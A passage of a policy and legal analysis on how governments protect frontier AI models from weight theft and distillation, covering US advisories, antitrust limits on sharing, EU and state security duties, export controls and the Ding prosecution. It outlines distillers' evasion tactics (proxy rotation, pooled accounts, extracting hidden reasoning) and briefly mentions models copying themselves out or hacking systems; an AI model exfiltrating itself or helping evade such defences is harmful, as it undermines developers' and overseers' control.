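The American developers restrict access from China, so the companies go through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". They also spread requests across the developers' interfaces, cloud providers and aggregators (services that offer many companies' models through one connection). Some of these routes automatically remove information about the user. If a developer blocks one route, software moves the traffic to another. The companies cut costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams.

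SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that DeepSeek prompted models to narrate their reasoning step by step, because a student model learns more from the method than from the answer alone. Developers try to hide this reasoning. It also reports that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, and that StepFun grouped its employees' accounts into pools and balanced the load between them.

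Some of this looks like intelligence that a developer could not have bought. An American company can see from its logs that thousands of accounts behave alike, but not how StepFun's staff share those accounts or that a rival's server is handling the rest of the traffic. Other parts came from the industry itself. SecureWorld notes that the agencies rely on companies' disclosures for the claim that some proxy networks run tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts at once.

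Some of the advisory's details are also inconsistent. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025 and put R1's release in early 2025. Yet the sources they list include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then the end date is wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence, so training on its answers would not normally evade any restriction. These problems do not refute the main accusation, but anyone basing a penalty on the advisory would need the underlying records.

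The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns.

They recommend that developers take three immediate steps. The first is to look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that reach their maximum usage immediately or subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their price. The second is to "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is worth less. The third is to share intelligence with one another, cloud platforms and aggregators.

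The second step is the most contentious. A developer might reduce the depth of a model's reasoning or vary its style without telling the account holder, since a distiller who knew about the change would switch accounts. The agencies want developers to treat safety researchers and outside evaluators differently and inform them of any changes. But a developer first has to tell these groups apart, and a bank that sends a million similar queries a day may look like a distiller. SecureWorld adds that honest heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers. Distillers can also adapt. They already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, according to the agencies, and they can now read the list of warning signs.

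The advisory offers companies fairly modest help. It does not promise further warnings, and it covers only distillation, not weight theft. The agencies call for "effective information-sharing" between government, industry and allied countries (Johnson, 2026, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*), but they do not say who should organise it.

### The antitrust obstacle

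Developers need to share information because each sees only part of a copying campaign. Suppose someone trying to copy AI models runs 30,000 accounts, spread evenly across three developers and two cloud platforms. Each company then sees 6,000 customers with moderate usage. If all five pooled their records, they might find that the same few payment cards were used for all 30,000 accounts.

US antitrust law makes AI companies nervous about working together to catch distillers. It forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging commercial information can itself be illegal or help prove such an agreement. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses. The companies would want to exchange customers' names, payment details and usage, and perhaps agree to cut off the same customers. To an outsider, that might look like competitors swapping customer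 lists and organising a boycott.

One possible model for a solution is the joint policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in April 2014. The agencies said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the information is usually technical, like the signature of a malicious program, and very different from prices or production plans. This reasoning fits weight theft well, because the technical details that other developers need after an attack reveal little about anyone's business. It fits distillation less well, because the evidence is largely information about customers. The statement also describes only how the two agencies intend to enforce the law, so an excluded customer could still sue.

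Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law lets companies exchange indicators of cyber threats, or ways of defending against them, for a cybersecurity purpose without violating antitrust law, and it protects them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. But its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. This exclusion might apply to distillers, whom the September advisory describes as violating developers' terms of use. Developers could argue that using false identities, proxies and jailbreaks goes well beyond breaking a contract, and that a business account is not a consumer account. These are good arguments, but a court might not accept them.

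The 2015 law is also temporary. It lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November and extended it early in 2026, but only until 30 September 2026, three days before the NSPM-11 deadline. A company that wants to rely on the law should check whether Congress has renewed it again, and for how long.

The Justice Department and the FTC do not appear to have issued equivalent guidance for AI developers. The September advisory would likely have cited such guidance but did not, and SecureWorld found that the agencies had not specified what legal protection participating companies would need. A company can still describe a planned exchange to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The 2014 statement built on such a letter, which the department sent to an electricity research body in 2000.

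Developers could also get around the problem by sharing information through the government. Each developer would report suspicious accounts to an agency, which would combine the reports and send warnings back without revealing whose customers were involved. Rivals would have much less direct contact, but they would have to trust the agency with their customer records.

### Trusting the government with secrets

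Much of the help described so far requires a company to share sensitive information. Testers learn where its defences are weak, vetting officers learn who its key people are, and threat analysts may need its network logs. If an agency leaks this information or a hacker steals it from the agency, the company's models and know-how become easier to steal.

The main test of this trust in 2026 is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June. It lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order's policy statement includes protecting American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries",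 but none of its operative clauses assigns anyone to protect models from theft.

The order's safeguards for companies take up part of one sentence, which makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The list is good because it covers both outside hackers and disloyal officials, and the word "use" suggests limits on what agencies may do with what they learn. But the protection depends on what officials consider "appropriate", and companies cannot enforce either this order or NSPM-11.

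The order also doesn't define "access", and that definition may matter more than any of the safeguards. Government testers could query the model as a customer would, which leaves the weights where they are, but if the developer sends the weights to a government computer, there is a second copy to steal. The testers may prefer to have the copy, because their questions are classified too and the NSA may not want to type them into a company's servers. A sensible compromise might be an isolated machine on the developer's premises, with staff from both sides present, but the order doesn't require one.

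Lawyers noticed these gaps quickly. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) advises developers to weigh the intellectual-property and competitive implications before joining the early-access scheme or the clearinghouse. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' advice, recommends that developers find out what they will have to share, who will receive it, and how the recipients will protect model weights and trade secrets. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, observes that the order leaves open how the government might obtain a model if its developer declines, and that the president still has powers to demand information from companies.

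The detailed terms should be in the framework that the order told officials to design within 60 days. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that officials had finished on time and would not disclose the contents. The tests and thresholds are classified, and the White House has kept the framework private even though it is not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, so at least those three companies have some idea of the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from left and right wanted the text published. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

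The public therefore knows almost nothing about how the framework protects what companies hand over. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which explains why they might take part but not what happens to their secrets afterwards. The government has a decent reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them or an attacker could learn from them, but that reason does not apply to the rules on how companies' material is stored, when it is deleted and who may see it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* similarly suggests that officials could keep their tests classified and still publish a rough threshold, so that developers know whether the review applies to them.

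Older laws give companies some protection. It is a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and agencies can withhold them from people who request government records. These laws punish or prevent disclosure by officials, but they don't make a government server harder to hack. A developer that takes part would be better protected by a signed agreement that specifies the form of access, limits the number of people involved, sets a date for deletion and requires the agency to report any breach within hours.

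However, a company that feels unable to refuse the government may be in a weak position to insist on good terms for its secrets. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, in an article also by Conner, concludes that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only.

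### Proposals for more help, and the British approach

On 14 May 2026, three weeks before NSPM-11, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published a memo on what the government should do about models with strong hacking abilities. Its authors, O'Brien, Rosen and Covino, were responding to Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. PYMNTS's *IAPS Recommends Federal Action to Secure Frontier AI Models From Theft* lists their proposals on theft and sabotage:

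- Agencies should speed up technical standards for high-security data centres.
- They should work with industry to test advanced security measures.
- They should extend existing partnerships to the buildings and networks that house model weights, so that owners can volunteer for government threat detection.
- They should gather more intelligence on how adversaries develop and use frontier AI.

IAPS also wants a central federal hub for information about AI risks and a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. IAPS asked the White House for a national security strategy on frontier AI, according to Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks*.

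NSPM-11 took up some of these proposals. It lists joint exercises and better data-centre security as options, and it orders more intelligence collection. The threat-detection proposal goes further. The government would help watch for intruders where weights are stored, instead of sending occasional warnings. That could catch a state attacker whose methods only an intelligence agency recognises. It would also put government sensors on the networks of companies that hold their customers' private conversations, so the companies' consent would have to be real and the limits on the data strict. The proposed hub is broader than the clearinghouse, which deals with software flaws.

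British help is relevant because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and it comes mainly from two bodies. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, runs Early Warning, a free service that alerts organisations that sign up when its information feeds suggest their networks have been compromised. It also publishes Secure Innovation with the National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic security service MI5. This guidance advises young technology companies on matters such as risky investors and partners, but neither it nor Early Warning was designed for frontier AI developers.

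The two countries also advise companies jointly. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) announced best practices from the NSA's AI Security Center, written with British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. The guidance is for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else, such as a hospital or bank that hosts a model on its own servers. A company that trains frontier models would need advice on a much harder problem.

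## Requiring companies to guard weights and keep know-how at home

Because companies can decline help or ignore published guidance, some governments have placed legal duties on those that hold the models. Security laws require developers to protect their weights, or at least to disclose how they do so. Export rules restrict what may leave the country, whether model files, training methods or researchers who know those methods.

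### The European security duty

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it is based. Article 55(1)(d), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, covers only models with "systemic risk". Their providers must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train, a threshold that every current frontier model probably exceeds.

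"Adequate" is vague, but *Recital 115* in the Act's preamble, published on the European Commission's website, narrows it a little. It says companies should "duly consider" accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft, and could protect themselves by securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Courts can use the recital to interpret the Act, but it does not bind companies. The mention of algorithms suggests that the duty extends to some know-how. The list does not include distillation, and a regulator would have to read "model theft" very broadly to cover a customer who trains on a model's answers.

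Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with Article 55 by relying on the Code until a European technical standard replaces it. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

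Under the Code, a company first chooses a "Security Goal", which states which attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any "other expected threat actors", given what the model can do. To meet the goal, the company should keep a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights, encrypt the copies, limit how fast data can leave through any software that can access them, and run background checks on staff who could gain access. It should also confine its models so that they cannot copy themselves out. It may replace a measure listed in the Code with another that achieves the same objective. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, explains in its analysis of the Code that a company that finds the remaining risk unacceptable must reduce it before going ahead.

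Every signatory must plan for roughly the attackers in SL3, the middle level on RAND's scale. A draft of March 2025 referred to SL3 by name, but the final text doesn't specify a level. A company has to defend against a foreign intelligence service only if it "expects" one to attack, and developers have a financial reason not to. US agencies have publicly accused Chinese companies of copying leading American developers' models, so those developers would find it hard to claim credibly that they expect no such attack. But the accusations concern distillation, and a developer could still say that nobody has shown it a state-backed attempt to steal its weights.

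The Code also exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model anybody can download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing it. If open models keep following the best closed ones as closely as they have, the duty to protect a given model may last less than a year. A more serious gap is that the Act may not cover unreleased research models. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, which may leave out a model that a developer uses only inside its American offices, however valuable it would be to a thief.

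The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Its powers since then include requesting information, accessing models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine providers that break the rules deliberately or negligently, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In June 2026 the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, but the delay does not affect these enforcement powers.

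### State laws and defence contracts

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets or their own security.

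The law sets no minimum level of security. A company complies if it keeps to the framework it publishes, however modest, so a careful lawyer would advise promising little to reduce the risk of a violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered, and far less than strong security costs.

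SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that lost its best model to a foreign intelligence service might not have to report the theft. The EU's Code is stricter on this point. A signatory must notify the Commission's AI Office of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of a model's weights, within five days of learning of it.

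New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to report theft of weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended law follows California's closely but is somewhat tougher. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises from $1 million to $3 million for repeat violations.

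A developer can probably satisfy the European and Californian rules with much the same document. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, combined requirements from the Code and SB 53 in a single outline for a company's safety and security framework. The two state laws may not last. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could replace them. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. A federal copy of SB 53 would apply nationwide but would still contain no minimum standard.

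Congress has asked for an actual standard in one area, defence purchasing. President Trump signed the defence act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* summarises two relevant sections. Section 1512 requires a security policy for the Pentagon's own AI systems, covering threats such as unauthorised access and jailbreaks. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys. The definition of covered AI includes source code, model weights and the methods and algorithms used to develop a system, so section 1513 covers know-how more clearly than either state law.

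Section 1513 gives the task to the Pentagon, and a contractor has no new duty until the requirements appear in its contract. The requirements will bind only companies that want to sell to the Pentagon. A developer could keep its government version on a carefully guarded server and store nearly identical weights on a less secure server for its other customers. To prevent this, the Pentagon would have to write its terms to cover every copy, and companies would probably object that most of their business has nothing to do with defence.

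Federal review of new models may add further conditions. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes reports that companies must hold submitted models in high-security environments, keep detailed access logs, and limit their own employees' access during the 30-day review under the June executive order. Limiting employees' access reduces the number of insiders who could steal a model. It may also prevent a company from using its best model for its own research for a month, which is a large sacrifice for joining a scheme that is officially voluntary.

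### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a joint commitment that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, contains nothing specific on theft. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The controls are meant to protect the public from the models, and they concern what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and whether models "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

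The Accord is not law either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump told reporters AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly.

The companies have since added dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by 31 December the companies will form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies could include weight security in the standards and let the auditors test it, but they are not required to. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

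### Export controls on models

Under export law, the government decides which goods and technologies need a licence before they leave the country, and anyone who sends them abroad without one commits an offence. American law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country, so a company may need a licence to do it.

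In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule on "AI diffusion" that would have applied this system to model weights for the first time. Companies would have needed a licence to send the closed weights of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to most of the world, though those based in the United States and 18 allied countries could have used an exception for many destinations. The rule did not cover open-weight models or training methods. Most of it concerned chips. It divided the world into three groups of countries, capped how many advanced chips the middle group could buy, and set security conditions for large data centres abroad.

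On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These were mainly objections to the chip caps, which Nvidia and other companies had fought hard. The department dropped the control on weights along with the rest of the rule, apparently without much separate debate about its merits.

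The export licence requirement would have helped against theft only indirectly, since hackers would have ignored it. But a developer would have needed permission before placing a copy of its weights in a country whose intelligence services might seize it. Prosecutors would also have gained a simpler charge against an employee who sent the weights abroad. They would mainly have had to prove that the employee knowingly sent a controlled file without a licence, and not, as in a trade-secret case, that the company took reasonable measures to keep the information secret.

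Thirteen months later, the same department used export controls in a way no rule had prepared companies for. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter directing it to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence and security research institute. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no claim under their contracts. Access returned on 1 July.

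The order had little to do with theft. RUSI describes the reason as a disagreement over a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit, so the government was worried about what people could do with the models. The order did not require Anthropic to guard the weights any better, and it might have weakened security for a time if any of the engineers who defended the servers were foreign nationals. It did stop distillation of those two models completely, because no one could collect their answers to train on, but it also cut off legitimate users.

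The episode shows how much power the government can exert over a developer. The January 2025 rule had a published threshold, a list of exempt countries and four months' notice, while the June letter named two products and took effect immediately. The Center for American Progress called the use of export controls unprecedented. A developer planning its security can prepare for a rule like January's but hardly for an order like the June letter.

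Woodward and Rogoyski argue that other countries now know they can lose access to American models within days, and should hedge with open-weight models and their own computing capacity. RUSI expects some of them to turn to Chinese open models. If they do, American developers will have less revenue to spend on security, though officials may not see this effect for several years.

### Know-how and people

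Export controls are easier to apply to model weights than to know-how. The government can define a weight file by the computing power used to train it, but it would struggle to define "important training method" in a way that covered future breakthroughs without also covering textbook knowledge. American export rules generally do not apply to published information, and AI researchers publish a great deal. A strict rule on deemed exports would also affect the many foreign researchers in American laboratories, some of whom would probably take their knowledge elsewhere. Companies can't easily keep researchers from leaving either. California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, although departing researchers are still prohibited from taking trade secrets with them.

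China controls the export of some AI know-how directly. Its Commerce Ministry publishes a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, the ministry added several AI technologies, including systems that use data about users' behaviour to recommend content. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell TikTok's recommendation algorithm with the app. In January 2026 the ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with export rules. The review suggests that Beijing still considers know-how Chinese after its owners relocate.

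The evidence for limits on travel is weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets there. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and China does not appear to have published any such rule. This makes it hard to know how many people the limits affect, or whether the government or the company gave the order at DeepSeek.

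A travel ban addresses the main route by which know-how leaks. But a democratic government would have trouble imposing one on private employees who have no access to classified information, and a company that imposed one itself would lose staff to competitors that did not. A ban also cuts researchers off from colleagues abroad, from whom they may learn more than they give away.

### What a legal duty can achieve

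A duty has an advantage over an offer of help because it applies to competitors at the same time. If the authorities enforce it, a developer that spends heavily on security no longer falls behind a domestic rival that spends nothing. To see what makes enforcement work, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and industry. They concluded that a regime needs a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or lost benefits for companies that fail to comply. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more gaps in security remained.

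None of the Western measures has all four at full strength.

| Measure | Security requirement | Who verifies | Consequence of failure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | "Adequate" protection; details in the Code | The Commission's AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; recall | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Whatever the company's own framework contains | Attorney general, after the fact | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
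| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Defence act, section 1513 | For the Pentagon to write | The Pentagon | Depends on the contract | Depends on Pentagon rules |
| White House Accord | None on theft | Outside auditors chosen by the company | None | Voluntary |

The European law comes closest, but its weak point is verification. The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92, with independent experts if necessary. But evaluating a model mostly means asking it questions or examining its code, which reveals little about who has physical access to the server that stores the weights. The two articles do not clearly give inspectors a right to enter a data centre or test its security by trying to break in. RUSI adds that developers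 are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, and that the Code does not define the "appropriate access" outside evaluators should get.

A company can have a well-written policy on access to weights while a research team keeps a forgotten copy on an ordinary machine, and an official who reads only the policy will not find it. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) credit the Code with extensive cybersecurity requirements, but they worry about how much discretion the Act leaves to companies and whether governments can pay for the expertise to supervise them. Their article is about AI agents (systems that act with little supervision), but a shortage of expertise would also affect inspections of weight security.

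RAND's strictest option is designed to avoid this. Congress would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could inspect premises, run its own break-in tests, protect whistleblowers and suspend a company's operations. Mitch and colleagues rate this option high for security and likely compliance, but also as the most burdensome for industry. They rate authorisation for federal use, which resembles section 1513, as medium on all three counts. An industry-run certificate scores lower on security because strict requirements would deter companies from joining. Self-regulation with government help, roughly the current federal policy, scores low on security and compliance and imposes almost no burden. These ratings are researchers' judgements about regimes that do not yet exist, so they should carry less weight than the findings about the seven real ones, but the order of the options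 seems right.

Even a strict regulator could not make companies meet SL5 now, because that level is still years away, even with government support. If a legislature demanded it tomorrow, companies would either stop operating or claim on paper to have protection they lacked. It would make more sense to require SL3 now and raise the standard as new equipment becomes available, with public money for measures that no company could justify to its investors. The Code allows for something like this, since a company must reconsider its Security Goal as its models become more capable.

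Fining a developer for the theft of its weights also raises a problem of fairness, because the fine adds to the losses of a company that is already the victim of a crime. The EU avoids the worst of this by requiring intent or negligence, so a company with good defences should not be fined merely because a state got through them. But the company will not know in advance which defences a regulator will consider good enough. The prospect of a fine may also discourage it from searching thoroughly for intruders or reporting those it finds. A legislature could reduce this problem by promising lower penalties to companies that report quickly, and by punishing failure to report more severely than the failed defence.

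Smaller developers would find the expense hardest to bear, because a vetting department or an isolated network costs nearly as much for one model as for five. To address this, California and New York exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from their main duties, and the EU sets a threshold for computing power. But a small company with a very capable model may fall below the revenue limit, and its weights would be just as useful to a thief. Even a well-designed threshold leaves the developer to pay for guarding the model, and does not make theft more expensive for a foreign company that succeeds.

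## Punishing those who take models

A government can punish theft by prosecuting the people involved, blocking exports to their companies, or freezing the companies' property. In 2026 an American judge sentenced an engineer who took AI know-how from Google, and the State Department sanctioned his company and its investors. US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of distillation, but there is no public sign that the agencies have penalised any of them for it. Part of the reason is that American law, which deals well with break-ins and disloyal employees, may not treat distillation as theft.

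### What prosecutors can charge

Theft of trade secrets is the most useful charge. It covers anyone who takes a secret, or receives one knowing it was stolen, for the economic benefit of anyone but the owner. Prosecutors must also prove that the person intended or knew that the offence would harm the owner. Economic espionage is a similar offence, but the person must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or one of its bodies or agents. It carries a maximum prison term of 15 years, compared with 10 for theft of trade secrets. Neither offence requires a break-in, so both can apply to an employee who copied files they had permission to read.

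The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access only if they enter files or databases that are closed to them, not if they misuse those they are allowed to open. An outsider who breaks into a server to copy weights clearly commits this crime, but an engineer who handles the weights as part of the job and copies them for a rival probably doesn't. Prosecutors would then have to rely on trade-secret law.

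Prosecutors also need a defendant they can arrest, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. The department was able to bring Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal aircraft-engine secrets, to trial because he travelled to Belgium, which extradited him in 2018. An American judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

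### The Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarises the evidence from his trial. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

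The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, and included chip blueprints, so the case is about know-how rather than model weights.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and expanded the charges in February 2025. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial in San Francisco, a jury found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. The trade-secret convictions, which carried a maximum of 10 years in prison on each count, stood, and in September Ding received a 12-month prison sentence.

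The Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage convictions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing the trade-secret convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Prosecutors' evidence of a government link included Ding's presentations to investors, which cited Chinese policies favouring AI. Ding had also applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government and written that he planned to help China obtain internationally competitive computing power. But a founder seeking money in Shanghai might write such things whether or not any official wanted Google's files. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

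If the ruling survives the appeal, prosecutors will find it hard to bring espionage charges when a private company gains from a theft. The agencies' September advisory claimed only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation campaigns, which is much less than Chhabria required. The case was also slow. The first charge came nearly two years after the first upload, and the sentence came more than four years after it. AI methods improve so quickly that a competitor could have got most of the value out of the files by then.

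On 19 October 2026, the State Department added sanctions on five Chinese entities: Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, and three investment vehicles linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The Treasury's entry for one of the investment vehicles, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), freezes its property, prohibits all transactions with it except importing goods, and restricts loans from American banks. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition", promised unspecified "necessary measures" and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

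Sanctioning the investors may deter more theft than the prison sentence does. An incubator that backs many start-ups has far more to lose than one engineer, and it can ask founders where their technology came from before funding them.

The government imposed these sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which took effect in January 2023. The act requires penalties only after the president identifies a foreign entity as responsible for significant trade-secret theft in a report to Congress. The president then "shall impose 5 or more" penalties from a list, according to the text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the first sanctions under the law came in February 2026. They targeted Operation Zero, a Russian broker of hacking tools, along with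 its owner and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates.

### Is distillation theft or breach of contract?

The leading American developers' terms forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competing model, a practice known as distillation, so anyone who does this almost certainly breaches a contract. The developer can sue for damages, but the defendant may have no property in the United States. Prosecutors can bring a case only if the conduct is a crime, and no American court appears to have decided whether large-scale distillation is one.

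Trade-secret law may not cover distillation, because a trade secret has to be secret and developers sell their models' answers to anyone who pays. Federal trade-secret law also allows people to learn a secret by reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. A distiller's lawyer would argue that distillation is reverse engineering. Developers can reply that the same law lists misrepresentation as an improper way to learn a secret, and that the accused companies used false identities.

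Developers can also cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a rival used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that this could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. The comparison is imperfect because the program copied part of the stored database behind the quotes, whereas a distiller never recovers the teacher's weights. The developer's case is stronger if the copier extracted a model's hidden reasoning, since the developer deliberately keeps that from customers.

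The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act raises a similar problem. A customer with a valid account has permission to send queries, so after *Van Buren*, misusing the answers is probably not a crime under the Act. Returning under a false name after the developer has closed the account is more serious. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Act, but that Power Ventures violated it by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

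Prosecutors could also charge wire fraud, which covers obtaining property by lying over a network. The Supreme Court made some of these cases easier in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) by ruling that lying to get a contract can be fraud even if the liar did not mean to cause a financial loss. A defendant could still argue that a model's answers are not "property". Copyright gives developers little help, because the US Copyright Office does not register text without a human author.

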